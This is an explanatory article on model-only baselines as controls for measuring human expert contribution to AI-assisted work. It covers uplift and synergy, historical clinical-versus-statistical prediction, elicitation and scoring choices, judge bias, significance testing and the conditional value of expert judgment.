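# Model-generated baselines as controls for measuring human expert contribution

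## What a model-only baseline is and what it is meant to measure

A model-only baseline is the output or score of an AI model that does a task with no human help beyond the instructions. Evaluators use it to measure what a human expert adds to the work, much as medical researchers use a placebo group to measure what a drug adds to ordinary recovery.

Suppose a food regulator pays a toxicologist for a report on a new additive. The toxicologist works with an AI assistant, and examiners mark the report at 75 out of 100. The regulator then gives the same brief and documents to the assistant alone, and the same examiners, who do not know which report is which, mark the result at 70. The toxicologist's report is better, but the regulator could have had most of its quality without the toxicologist, and could not have learned this from the mark of 75 alone.

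Older tools rarely called for this kind of check. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, point out that a calculator does not decide what to compute and a book does not apply the facts it holds. An AI assistant, however, can often do the entire task. Someone who pastes the task into it and sends back the reply may score as well as a skilled user, in which case the score measures the AI.

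### Three arms and three differences

A control is a comparison case that leaves out the thing under test. *Typical Business Forecasting Process* (2016), a blog post from the statistical software company SAS, explains the idea with a cold remedy. Nearly everyone gets over a cold, so a patient's recovery after taking a pill is little evidence that the pill works. Testing the pill means checking whether people who took it recover faster, or suffer less, than people who did not.

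With people and AI there are two things to leave out, so a full experiment has three arms. In the human-only arm people do the task without the model. In the model-only arm the model does it without people. In the team arm people do it with the model. Say the regulator repeats the exercise over many additives and finds that toxicologists alone average 60, the model alone averages 70, and toxicologists with the model average 75. Those three scores give three differences:

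- **Uplift** is the team score minus the human-only score: 75 − 60 = 15. This is what the model adds to the person.
- **Contribution over the model** is the team score minus the model-only score: 75 − 70 = 5. This is what the person adds to the model. (If the expert works without AI, the expert's own score takes the place of the team score, and here the result would be 60 − 70 = −10.)
- **Synergy** is the team score minus the better of the two solo scores: 75 − 70 = 5.

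Uplift minus contribution over the model equals the model's score alone minus the person's score alone. Here the model leads by 10, so the toxicologists could have gained 10 of the 15 points of uplift by handing in the model's report unchanged. Synergy is always the smaller of uplift and contribution over the model, which here is contribution over the model because the model is the stronger partner.

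Which difference matters depends on the decision. If the regulator is deciding whether to buy the assistant for its toxicologists, uplift is the relevant measure, and 15 points is a strong case for buying. If it is deciding whether to keep a toxicologist in the process at all, it has to weigh the 5 points of quality the toxicologist adds to the model's work against the toxicologist's fee instead. Synergy shows whether the pair outperforms both the toxicologist alone and the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) argue in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that most people who promote human-AI teams have synergy in mind, because otherwise one would just use the better of the two. They also defend the human-only comparison where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a qualified person must write the report, the regulator cannot use the model alone, even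 though it scores 70, and can reasonably care only about the move from 60 to 75.

The model-only arm is needed to detect when people are just copying the model. If every toxicologist pastes the brief into the assistant and signs whatever comes back, the team average is 70. An experiment with only the other two arms would report an uplift of 10 points, and the collaboration would look successful even though the toxicologists contributed nothing beyond the model's output. Vaccaro and colleagues criticize much of the research on generative AI for reporting results for people alone and people with AI, but not for AI alone. Their meta-analysis, which included only experiments with all three scores, found that the average team beat people alone but did not beat the better of the two partners.

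Two of the cases they describe, both from one set of experiments, show how widely the differences can vary. The experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%. One task was to spot fake hotel reviews, and the other was to classify pictures of birds.

| Case | Human-only | Model-only | Team | Uplift | Contribution over the model | Synergy |
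|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology example | 60 | 70 | 75 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Same example, everyone copies | 60 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | 14 | −4 | −4 |
| Bird pictures | 81 | 73 | 90 | 9 | 17 | 9 |

Measured by uplift, AI seems more useful for judging hotel reviews, where it raised people's accuracy by 14 points, than for classifying birds, where it raised it by 9. But the AI judged hotel reviews more accurately alone than with people involved, while people classifying birds added 17 points to the AI's accuracy.

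Riedl and Weidmann (2026) report real figures close to the toxicology example in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, which analyzed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 71% alone, and people working with it did better than either. A much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 39% alone. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Simply adding those gains to the 55.5% and subtracting each model's own score puts people's contribution over the model at roughly 8 points with GPT-4o and over 30 with Llama. The contribution depends on which model is the baseline, so a figure that does not name the model is close to meaningless.

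Riedl and Weidmann also warn that comparing averages with and without AI cannot separate real joint work from copying the AI's answers. To check for this, they looked at questions the AI could not solve alone. People still improved on those with the AI's help, which copying would not explain.

Uplift and contribution over the model can also differ for an individual person. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the AI was right 85% of the time, no worker was more accurate alone, and every worker had a positive uplift from its recommendations. But in the paper's test, a collaboration succeeded only if the worker's accuracy with the AI's help exceeded 85%. When workers knew that others could see how much they relied on the AI, about a quarter of those who would otherwise have passed this test fell short. A person's contribution over the model therefore depends partly on the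 conditions under which they work.

Terminology varies across the literature. Vaccaro and colleagues call a gain over both the human alone and the AI alone "strong synergy" and count uplift as one kind of "weak synergy". MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, a plain-language account of the same research, calls uplift "augmentation". Riedl and Weidmann use "synergy" for the gain over the human alone, so their 24-point gain is uplift as defined above.

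### Judging people and judging models

AI developers have long made the opposite comparison, testing models against a human baseline. Switching the baseline changes only the sign of the result. If a person scores 60 and a model scores 70, the difference is +10 with the human score as the baseline and −10 with the model score as the baseline.

The purpose still changes how one should build the test. Peh and colleagues sort existing practice by why the testers ran the AI on the questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions meant to measure AI, admitted a question only if leading models failed it. Universities have run ChatGPT on their examinations to find the ones it can pass, so that they can keep it out. Peh and colleagues run the AI on workplace tasks to measure the person, specifically what difference someone's judgment and actions make to work done with an AI. They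 call the AI's solo performance "the baseline against which the construct becomes visible", where a construct is the attribute that a tester wants to measure.

The two uses also err in opposite directions when the control is weak. The model looks better than it should if a developer compares it with bored or unqualified people, and the expert looks better than they should if an evaluator gives the model a careless one-line prompt. Readers should therefore check the control most closely, because the evaluator had the least reason to put effort into it.

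### Formulas and forecasters

Psychologists had this argument long before language models existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting how people will turn out. In the clinical method, an expert thinks over the evidence. In the statistical, or actuarial, method, a clerk puts a few facts into a formula. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's accounts of several studies that compared the two. In one, by Theodore Sarbin, counselors at the University of Minnesota predicted the grades of 162 new students. The counselors had test scores, questionnaires and an interview with each student, while the clerk had high school rank and one aptitude score. For women the two methods did about equally well, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.70 between prediction and outcome. For men the correlation was 0.35 for the counselors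 and 0.45 for the clerk.

Another of the studies, by Melton, had something close to a team arm. Fourteen counselors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students, and eleven of them were less accurate than a two-variable equation. The other three were more accurate, but not significantly. When counselors knew the equation's answer before predicting, they tended to do worse than the equation, a result of borderline significance. But when the poor predictors could consult the equation's table, they predicted as well as the good ones. In today's terms, the weaker counselors got uplift from the formula, and the counselors' contribution over it was probably negative.

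Meehl counted between 16 and 20 usable studies, depending on how strict one was, and the formula did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one. He cautioned that some of the clinicians had unknown qualifications and that some researchers had tuned their formulas on the same cases they then predicted. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later reported that the one exception rested on a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. Across 136 studies, they found 64 that favored the formula, 64 rough ties and 8 that favored the clinician, even though the clinician had more information in most of the studies.

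Their rules for admitting a study carry over to AI almost unchanged. They required clinicians and formulas to predict the same cases, and excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to judge the difficult ones while the formula had to predict them all. Some of the formulas used human judgments as inputs, however, which complicates reading the evidence as machines beating people. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, a 30-item scale correctly predicted 90% of full remissions, against 52% for the psychiatrists, but many of the items were impressions that psychiatric examiners had formed of the patient. The study showed that the scale combined those impressions better than the psychiatrists did, not that the examiners were unnecessary.

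Business forecasters developed a similar control for more practical reasons. In many companies, software predicts next month's sales, and then an analyst or manager adjusts the number. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) describes a way to check whether the adjustment is worth making. The method measures forecast value added, which is the change in forecast error that one step or participant causes. The analyst keeps the forecast from every stage, along with a "naïve" forecast that repeats the last observed figure, and compares them all with actual sales. In Gilliland's example, the average error is 50% for the naïve forecast, 40% for the software's forecast, and 42% for the final forecast after management's adjustment.

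The final forecast is 8 points better than the naïve forecast but 2 points worse than the software's, so the managers' changes made the software's forecast less accurate. Both comparisons are correct, but only the second isolates the managers' contribution, because they started from the software's forecast. Similarly, an evaluator who compares an expert using this year's AI with a much older model working alone may credit the expert with gains that came from the newer model.

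Averages of this kind can hide useful people or habits. *Effect Of Override Size On Forecast Value Add*, an MIT case study of 703 adjustments, found that the smallest quarter did little for accuracy. Larger cuts tended to help, while larger increases hurt, often because someone was under pressure to hit a financial target. Gilliland describes how the mattress maker Tempur-Pedic reduced frivolous adjustments when it stopped requiring salespeople to adjust every forecast and instead challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner" who produced the computer-generated forecasts.

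### What would have happened otherwise

The method assumes that the baseline shows what would have happened without the expert. In sales forecasting this is nearly true by construction, because the software produces its forecast before the manager adjusts it, and the warehouse would have received that forecast if the manager had been on holiday. Gilliland cautions that a forecast can be a fair standard of comparison and still be a bad basis for planning. A company that planned by the naïve forecast would gear up for 1,000 units a week after one strong week and cut back to 100 after a weak one, and its planners would soon start ignoring the forecasts.

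The assumption is much shakier for the toxicologist's report. The regulator had to create the model's version specially, and somebody had to write the brief and choose the documents. If the toxicologist did this, the model's score of 70 already reflects some of the toxicologist's expertise. Without the toxicologist, the regulator also might not have used the model's report. It might have hired a different toxicologist, had a junior official work with the assistant, or gone without a report. As Vaccaro and colleagues note, there are also tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone but can do with the other's help, and these may have no solo score. Subtracting 70 from 75 gives the toxicologist's contribution only if the regulator would otherwise have used the report that scored 70.

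## How the baseline is produced and scored

The model in the toxicology example scored 70, but it might have scored 60 or 80 if evaluators had set it up differently. The score depends on which version they pick, what instructions they write, what they let the model look up, how long they let it work, and which of its answers they mark. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, time and repeated attempts that evaluators use to get a model's best performance. If it is done carelessly, the model scores too low and the expert's contribution looks larger than it is. Careful elicitation often takes an expert too, whose skill then counts toward the model's score and can make the contribution being measured look too small.

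### Choosing the model and matching the information

If the expert worked with an AI, the baseline should come from the same version of the same AI. If the expert worked without AI, the obvious baseline is the best model the client could have used instead. An older or cheaper model would make the expert's contribution look larger than it was.

Researchers often test older or cheaper models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, compared the models in more than 12,000 papers with the strongest model publicly available at the time of each test. The median gap across papers was about 10 points on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, somewhat more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, only 18.4% of full-text papers stated a test date, so they had to estimate most of the dates. Among papers that stated a date, the median gap was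 under 4 points.

Results also depend on the exact model version. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026), seven models extracted measurements from 18 papers on heart-muscle proteins, and DeepSeek V4 scored 17.6 points higher than DeepSeek V3.2. The study used the models' public chat websites, which can add hidden instructions, memory and search. The same model may give different results through an API, or on the same website after an update.

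The model should get the same information as the expert. If the toxicologist can phone the manufacturer and the model sees only the brief, some of the toxicologist's advantage comes from the phone call. Access to the manufacturer may be a good reason to hire a toxicologist, but it isn't evidence of better judgment. Giving the model extra information biases the result the other way. Some mismatches are easy to overlook. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* tested the models on English versions of the cases and 30 gastroenterologists on Chinese versions, so translation could account for part of any difference. Unequal conditions also complicate biology uplift research in AI safety.

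A model may also have seen the answers in its training data. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this by collecting 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers tested five AI agents, which are models with software that lets them use tools, with and without web search. The best agent, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 problems with search and 46 without. The test without search is the better measure of what the model knows. But physicists normally consult the literature, so a baseline for a physicist's work should let the model do so too.

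### Writing the prompt and setting the limits

Romanov and colleagues measured how much a weaker prompt lowers a model's score on their own task. They gave each model a detailed prompt written by an expert. Then they gave it simpler instructions, had it write its own prompt, and used that prompt instead. Every model did worse with its own prompt. GPT-5.5 fell from 95.6% to 90.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by 32.5 points. The researchers attribute Gemini's drop to its failure to run the preparatory web searches they had asked for.

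An evaluator who keeps rewording the prompt until the score on the test tasks goes up has fitted the prompt to those tasks, which can favor the model. Meehl made the same complaint about researchers who tuned formulas on the cases they then predicted. It is safer to develop the prompt on other tasks and freeze it before the test.

The prompt should also state the rules, as in *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), a test of AI agents on physics research. Its instructions tell the agent to work within visible time limits without asking anyone for guidance, searching the web, or using outside agents. An agent that can't finish must submit its best partial result and explain what stopped it. At the deadline a program collects whatever is there.

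An agent's performance also depends on its scaffold, the software that determines when the model plans, uses a tool or checks its work. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds each on the same research and file-reading tasks. Changing the scaffold moved accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models tested. This contradicted Starace's prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. GPT-5.5's largest gap was about 6 points. Part of the effect may come from tools, because the simplest scaffold had a slightly different set. Pimpale and colleagues, whose 2025 results Starace cites, found a similar gap on programming tasks, where Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

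Time is harder to match, since an hour of a model's work is not equivalent to an hour of an expert's. Evaluators usually limit a model by tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, compares a tight token limit to testing a human expert "under severe time pressure". Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on a set of hard mathematics problems, on average across six models. On two software benchmarks, where the usual limits were already large, raising them added about 1 point or less. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores at a range of token budgets. Cost is another reasonable limit for a comparison with an expert. Chandra and colleagues put no cap on spending, and their best agent still averaged under $3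 a problem.

### Counting repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent try. The chance that five tries all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so at least one succeeds about 83% of the time. An expert who solves half of such tasks would score well above the model given one try but well below the same model given five.

The 83% success rate over five tries assumes that the tries are independent. If the model always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, its success rate is also 30%, but five tries won't raise it. The 83% also only helps a client who can tell which try succeeded. In some computer security tests, the model searches for a hidden code, and finding it proves success. Five toxicology reports include no such proof, so a regulator who picked one at random would have only a 30% chance of getting a successful one.

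McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and accuracy rose by 6 to 17 points over the first submission, depending on the benchmark. The gain was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where models gained 25 points if they were told after each submission whether it was right and 9 if they weren't. Even the 9 points are generous, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. On medical questions, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. If an expert is scored on a single report, the model should be scored on a single submission.

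### Refusals and broken runs

Sometimes a model refuses a task, runs out of time or crashes. Leaving those tasks out lets it skip the ones it can't do, an advantage that Grove and Meehl would not allow clinicians in their comparisons with formulas. Counting them as failures is fairer if the client would have received nothing. But if the test software caused the problem, this penalizes the model for the evaluator's mistake. As a compromise, the gastroenterology researchers resubmitted a refused question up to two more times, as an ordinary user might.

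The rule for scoring failed runs can change the result considerably. In Starace's experiment, a software fault broke many of Claude Opus 4.7's runs, mostly those with the two more elaborate scaffolds. The gap between scaffolds is 28 points if those runs are left out and 14 if they count as wrong answers.

### Why one run is not enough

An evaluator who runs the model several times has to combine the results into one score. In Romanov and colleagues' study, the model Kimi K2.6 scored 79.5%, 78.4%, 95.2%, 80.2% and 79.1% on five runs of the same task. The average is 82.5%, and the best run is 95.2%. Counting an item as correct when at least three of the five runs got it right gives a majority score of 89.0%. An expert who scored 90% would be 7.5 points above the average, 1 point above the majority score and 5.2 points below the best run.

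The best run is a fair baseline only if someone could have picked it out without the answer key. A majority vote, which Romanov and colleagues recommend, is fair if the client could cheaply run the model five times and take the most common answer. This works for short answers such as a temperature or a species, but there is no obvious way to apply it to essays.

A single run can reverse a finding. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once under each condition, and one agent, GLM 5.3, solved 21 problems with web search and 26 without it. In the run with web search, it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried the error through the rest, so the lower score probably doesn't mean that web search made it worse at physics.

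Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, studied this unreliability with questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of questions, each with one original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. They ran 18 models six times on every question and used the results to estimate how often one try succeeds, how often at least one of four tries succeeds, and how often all four succeed.

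| Correct runs out of six | One try | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |

The figures come from counting the ways to draw four of the six runs. If five runs are correct, for example, 5 of the 15 possible draws avoid the one failure, which gives 33%.

The strictest measure requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries but averaged only 86% on this measure. It also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the strict measure. Refusals explain some of the larger gap, because Opus 5.5 refused on only 1.6% of tries but this lowered its strict score from 67.4% to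 63.0%.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions it got right on only some runs. A majority vote can correct occasional errors but not those a model makes every time.

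These results don't mean that 86% is the right baseline for ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that some models had failed. Four people answered each original question once, and none tried the variants. They were right 90.8% of the time on the questions in the final exam, even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of the four solved. Comparing a person's single try with a model's 16 would be unfair to the model. When the expert does each task once, the model's average over several single runs is the better baseline. The strict score matters more to a client who plans to use the model's answers without checking them.

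### Human work inside the model-only score

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians on difficult cases in late 2023. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so working with physicians appears to have lowered its score by 16 points.

But even GPT-4 "alone" had human help. The researchers had developed its prompt over several rounds, while the physicians in the trial wrote their own. More than a quarter of the physicians had used such a chatbot once or never. Clinicians had also examined the patients and written up the findings. Goh and colleagues suggest that the prompt may explain the model's lead, and warn against concluding that the model should diagnose patients without a physician. The 92% is a reasonable estimate of how well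 GPT-4 would score if a hospital built a good prompt into its software and clinicians supplied the findings, but not of how well it would score if patients typed in their own symptoms.

Deciding what the task is can also be expert work. Chandra and colleagues gave their agents no hints, but physicists had written every problem, and each had a definite answer. They point out that a researcher reaches such a calculation only after choosing a worthwhile question and making it concrete. In their experience, current agents are much weaker at these steps. GPT-6 Astra's 98% is therefore a baseline only for the calculation, and a physicist could still contribute a lot to the whole project.

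A third way human input can enter a baseline is through people choosing among the model's attempts. First Proof, a challenge that tests AI on unpublished research problems in mathematics, forbids human mathematical input. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* describes the company's entry as having "limited human supervision". But OpenAI staff sometimes suggested strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, and asked the model to expand some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems they submitted "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". OpenAI acknowledges that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. Speaking to Scientific American about such entries, Lauren Williams, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, asked, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

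For the second round, the organizers ran every query themselves and had human referees judge the proofs, according to Harvard University. Running the queries themselves keeps other people from helping during the test, but human work can still enter beforehand. Nature reports that the winning system solved six of the ten problems by having a panel of chatbots vet and improve ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT on its own came third of four. The winning team had prepared by collecting 30 practice problems from other mathematicians.

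One remedy is to run two baselines. Suppose the regulator's assistant writes a report that scores 62 with a junior official's prompt and 70 with the toxicologist's prompt, while the toxicologist and the assistant working together score 75. The toxicologist adds 13 points over the first baseline and 5 over the second, and the 8-point difference is the value of the toxicologist's prompt. If the regulator can reuse that prompt for the next hundred additives, 70 is the fairer baseline for each new report. If every additive needs a new prompt from a toxicologist, 62 is closer to what the regulator would get without a toxicologist.

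### Marking the answers

Examiners should not know who wrote each text, because visible labels will often bias scores in the expert's favor. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people comparing two literary passages chose the AI's passage more often when it carried a human label, and AI models showed the same bias about two and a half times as strongly. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) likewise found that AI judges scored texts higher under human names than under AI names. The ten models in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as another's, whoever had produced it.

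An AI judge can still respond to style when the labels are hidden, and it tends to favor the model's work. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed an experiment in which five models chose between product descriptions written by people and by AI. The models preferred GPT-4's description 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the judge, while human judges preferred it 36% of the time. Żatuchin found no clear sign that models favored their own writing over that of other models, so using another company's model to judge GPT-4's work doesn't remove this bias.

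The order of the texts also affects the judge's choice. In one set of comparisons, one judge in that experiment chose the first description 92% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this bias from favoring either side, though it also makes real differences look smaller. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) lists length as another known bias, which favors the side that writes more.

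Human graders can miss flaws and disagree with each other. For *BankerToolBench* (2026), bankers compared pairs of AI-produced documents without knowing which model had made them. Many later admitted that they had missed critical checks, such as whether the numbers in a spreadsheet came from working formulas or had been typed in. A detailed marking scheme helps catch such flaws, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. Messer and colleagues, cited in *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), found almost no agreement among 28 graders in computing education who used the same scheme. Goh and colleagues had two physicians mark each case independently and discuss any scores that differed by more than 10%.

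Many researchers check an AI judge against a few human marks, report high agreement, and then analyze the AI's marks as if people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that this can produce false findings even when agreement is nearly perfect. A small, consistent bias toward one side barely lowers agreement, but over hundreds of marks it can look like a real difference in quality.

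Arawjo uses the human marks to estimate the AI judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose an AI judge gives the model's reports an average of 72 and the experts' reports 70. Toxicologists then mark a random sample of both sets without knowing which reports the model wrote. If the AI judge overrated the model's reports by 5 points and the experts' by 1, the corrected averages are 67 and 69, which puts the experts ahead. These bias estimates are uncertain, and Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human marks to compute them.

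### When the answer key is wrong

Chandra and colleagues avoided AI judges by asking for numerical answers that a program could check, but they at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers as wrong. They went back to the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts had fixed these, Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions in every such case. Without that check, the model's score would have been too low, and the experts would have received credit for wrong answers.

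Romanov and colleagues also found errors in their reference data, which came from a published review. It contained a wrong conversion factor, a wrong temperature and some misassigned magnesium values. They noticed the errors because nearly all the models disagreed with the reference in the same places.

An expert who writes the answer key can't also provide the human score for comparison, because it would be 100% by definition. Checking only the answers marked wrong can raise the model's score but never lower it, because it misses questions where the model and the key share an error. A fairer audit would also check a sample of the answers marked right.

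### Testing the difference

Suppose the regulator now marks 100 reports by the team and 100 by the model alone, on the same additives, as acceptable or not. It accepts 75 of the team's reports and 70 of the model's. Whether chance could explain the gap depends on how often the team and the model got different results on the same additive.

| | Model acceptable | Model not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
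| Team acceptable | 60 | 15 |
| Team not acceptable | 10 | 15 |

McNemar's test uses only the 25 additives on which the team or the model succeeded and the other failed, because the 75 on which both succeeded or both failed don't show which is better. If the two were equally good, each should succeed alone on about half of the 25. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the test statistic as the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, which here is (15 − 10)² / (15 + 10) = 1. The p-value is about 0.32, so a gap at least this large would turn up about a third of the time if there were no real difference. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) applies a correction for small counts, which would raise the p-value here to about 0.42.

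The 95% confidence interval for the team's advantage runs from roughly −5 to +15 points, so 100 additives are too few to tell whether the toxicologists add anything. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for how many would be enough. With this much disagreement, the regulator would need about 780 additives for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap. Kotawala also found that 4 of the 9 gaps between neighboring models in one top-ten ranking missed the same standard, even with more than 12,000 questions.

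Runs of the model on the same additive are related, so running it five times on each of 100 additives doesn't produce 500 independent results. The evaluator should average the five scores for each additive, then compare the averages using a paired t-test instead of McNemar's test. Similarly, if one toxicologist worked on all 100 reports, the result is about that toxicologist and may not hold for others.

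### What to report

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI for reporting tests of AI models. A report of a model-only baseline should state at least:

- the model, its exact version, the date of the test, and whether the evaluator used a chat website or a direct connection
- what information the model and the expert each had
- the full prompt, who wrote it, and which tasks they developed it on
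- the scaffold, tools, reasoning setting, and limits on time or tokens
- the number of runs, how much they varied, and how the evaluator combined or chose among them
- how refusals, crashes and unfinished runs counted
- any human help with specifying the task, prompting or selecting answers
- who or what marked the work, whether they knew its source, and how the evaluator checked the answer key
- the number of tasks, and the difference between the scores with its confidence interval

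## Why an expert who scores below the model can still add something

In the running example, toxicologists working alone average 60 and the model alone averages 70. These averages can't show that the toxicologists have nothing to offer. Suppose a toxicologist and the model each judge whether 100 additives are safe, and 20 of the additives are for baked goods. The model tends to miss the effects of heat on an additive, and it gets 10 of those 20 right and 60 of the other 80. The toxicologist, who used to work for a bakery, gets 18 of the 20 right but only 42 of the others. Overall, the model gets 70 right and the toxicologist gets 60. A regulator who follows the toxicologist on baked goods and the model on everything else gets 78 right.

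The toxicologist's knowledge is easy to find because it all concerns one kind of additive, but an expert's knowledge can also help a little in every case. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) simulated an outcome that is the sum of a recorded quantity, a hidden quantity and some noise. An algorithm sees only the recorded quantity and makes the best possible use of it. The expert notices only whether each quantity is positive or negative, and adds some noise to the prediction. The expert's mean squared error was 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33, and it was still 1.92 after the best linear rescaling of the expert's predictions. But those predictions contain some information about the hidden quantity, which no algorithm could extract from the recorded one. A rule that combined them well with the algorithm's predictions could reduce the error from 1.33 to about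 1.2.

### Conditional value

Comparing accuracy shows whether the expert or the model would do better alone. To find out what the expert could add, one has to compare the best decisions possible with the model's output and the best decisions possible with both the output and the expert's judgment. The difference is the expert's conditional value:

V(H | M) = L(M) − L(M, H)

Loss measures how badly a decision turns out, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. L(M) is the average loss under the best possible rule for turning the model's output into a decision. L(M, H) is the average loss under the best rule that can also use the human's judgment. V(H | M) can't be negative, because the second rule doesn't have to use the human's judgment.

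*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the reverse quantity, the value of an AI's output to someone who already has their own information. Its example is a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't.

In a million people, 1,000 have the disease and 999,000 do not. The AI flags 700 of the sick and 9,990 of the healthy, so someone it flags has a 700 in 10,690 chance of being sick, or about 6.5%. The doctor flags both groups at the same rates. If their errors are independent, they both flag 490 of the sick (70% of 70%) and about 100 of the healthy (1% of 1%), so someone they both flag has about an 83% chance of being sick.

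To turn this into a conditional value, suppose missing a sick person is as bad as treating a healthy one. Treatment then makes sense only when the chance of disease is above 50%.

| Rule | Sick people missed | Healthy people treated | Total errors per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone the AI flags | 300 | 9,990 | 10,290 |
| Treat nobody | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Treat people whom both flag | 510 | 100 | 610 |

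Without the doctor, the best policy is to ignore the AI and treat nobody, which results in 1,000 errors per million people. Adding the doctor reduces this to 610, so the doctor's conditional value is 390 errors avoided per million people. Starting from the 10,290 errors in the top row would wrongly credit the doctor with discovering that most of the AI's flags are false alarms, which a simple rule could allow for.

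The doctor doesn't have to be as good as the AI to add something. Suppose a weaker doctor flags 60% of the sick and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy. Treating everyone this doctor flags would cause about twice as many errors as treating everyone the AI flags. But when both flag someone, the chance of disease is about 68%, and treating only those people leads to about 780 errors. The weaker doctor therefore has a conditional value of 220, despite being worse than the AI on both rates.

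Conditional value depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as well as on what the expert knows. If treating a healthy person were nine times as bad as missing a sick one, treatment would require at least a 90% chance of disease. Two positives would not be enough, so nobody would be treated, and the first doctor's conditional value would be zero. The doctor's flag would still raise the estimated chance of disease from 6.5% to 83%, but it would no longer change any treatment decision.

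Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that this gap undermines many studies of expertise, because those studies test whether the expert improves the prediction, not whether the expert changes the decision. They paired an AI that reads chest X-rays with five radiologists on five conditions, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. On average, adding the radiologist's reading improved the prediction considerably. When false positives and false negatives counted equally, the reading tended to be worth more to the decision in cases where it added more information, and this held in all 25 combinations. When a false positive counted five times as much as a false negative, the same readings from the same radiologists had no estimated decision value in 18 of the 25.

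### Counting shared evidence twice

The 83% figure assumes that the doctor is no more likely to wrongly flag a healthy person whom the AI wrongly flags than any other healthy person. This is often untrue, because a harmless shadow can mislead both the AI and the doctor when they use the same X-ray.

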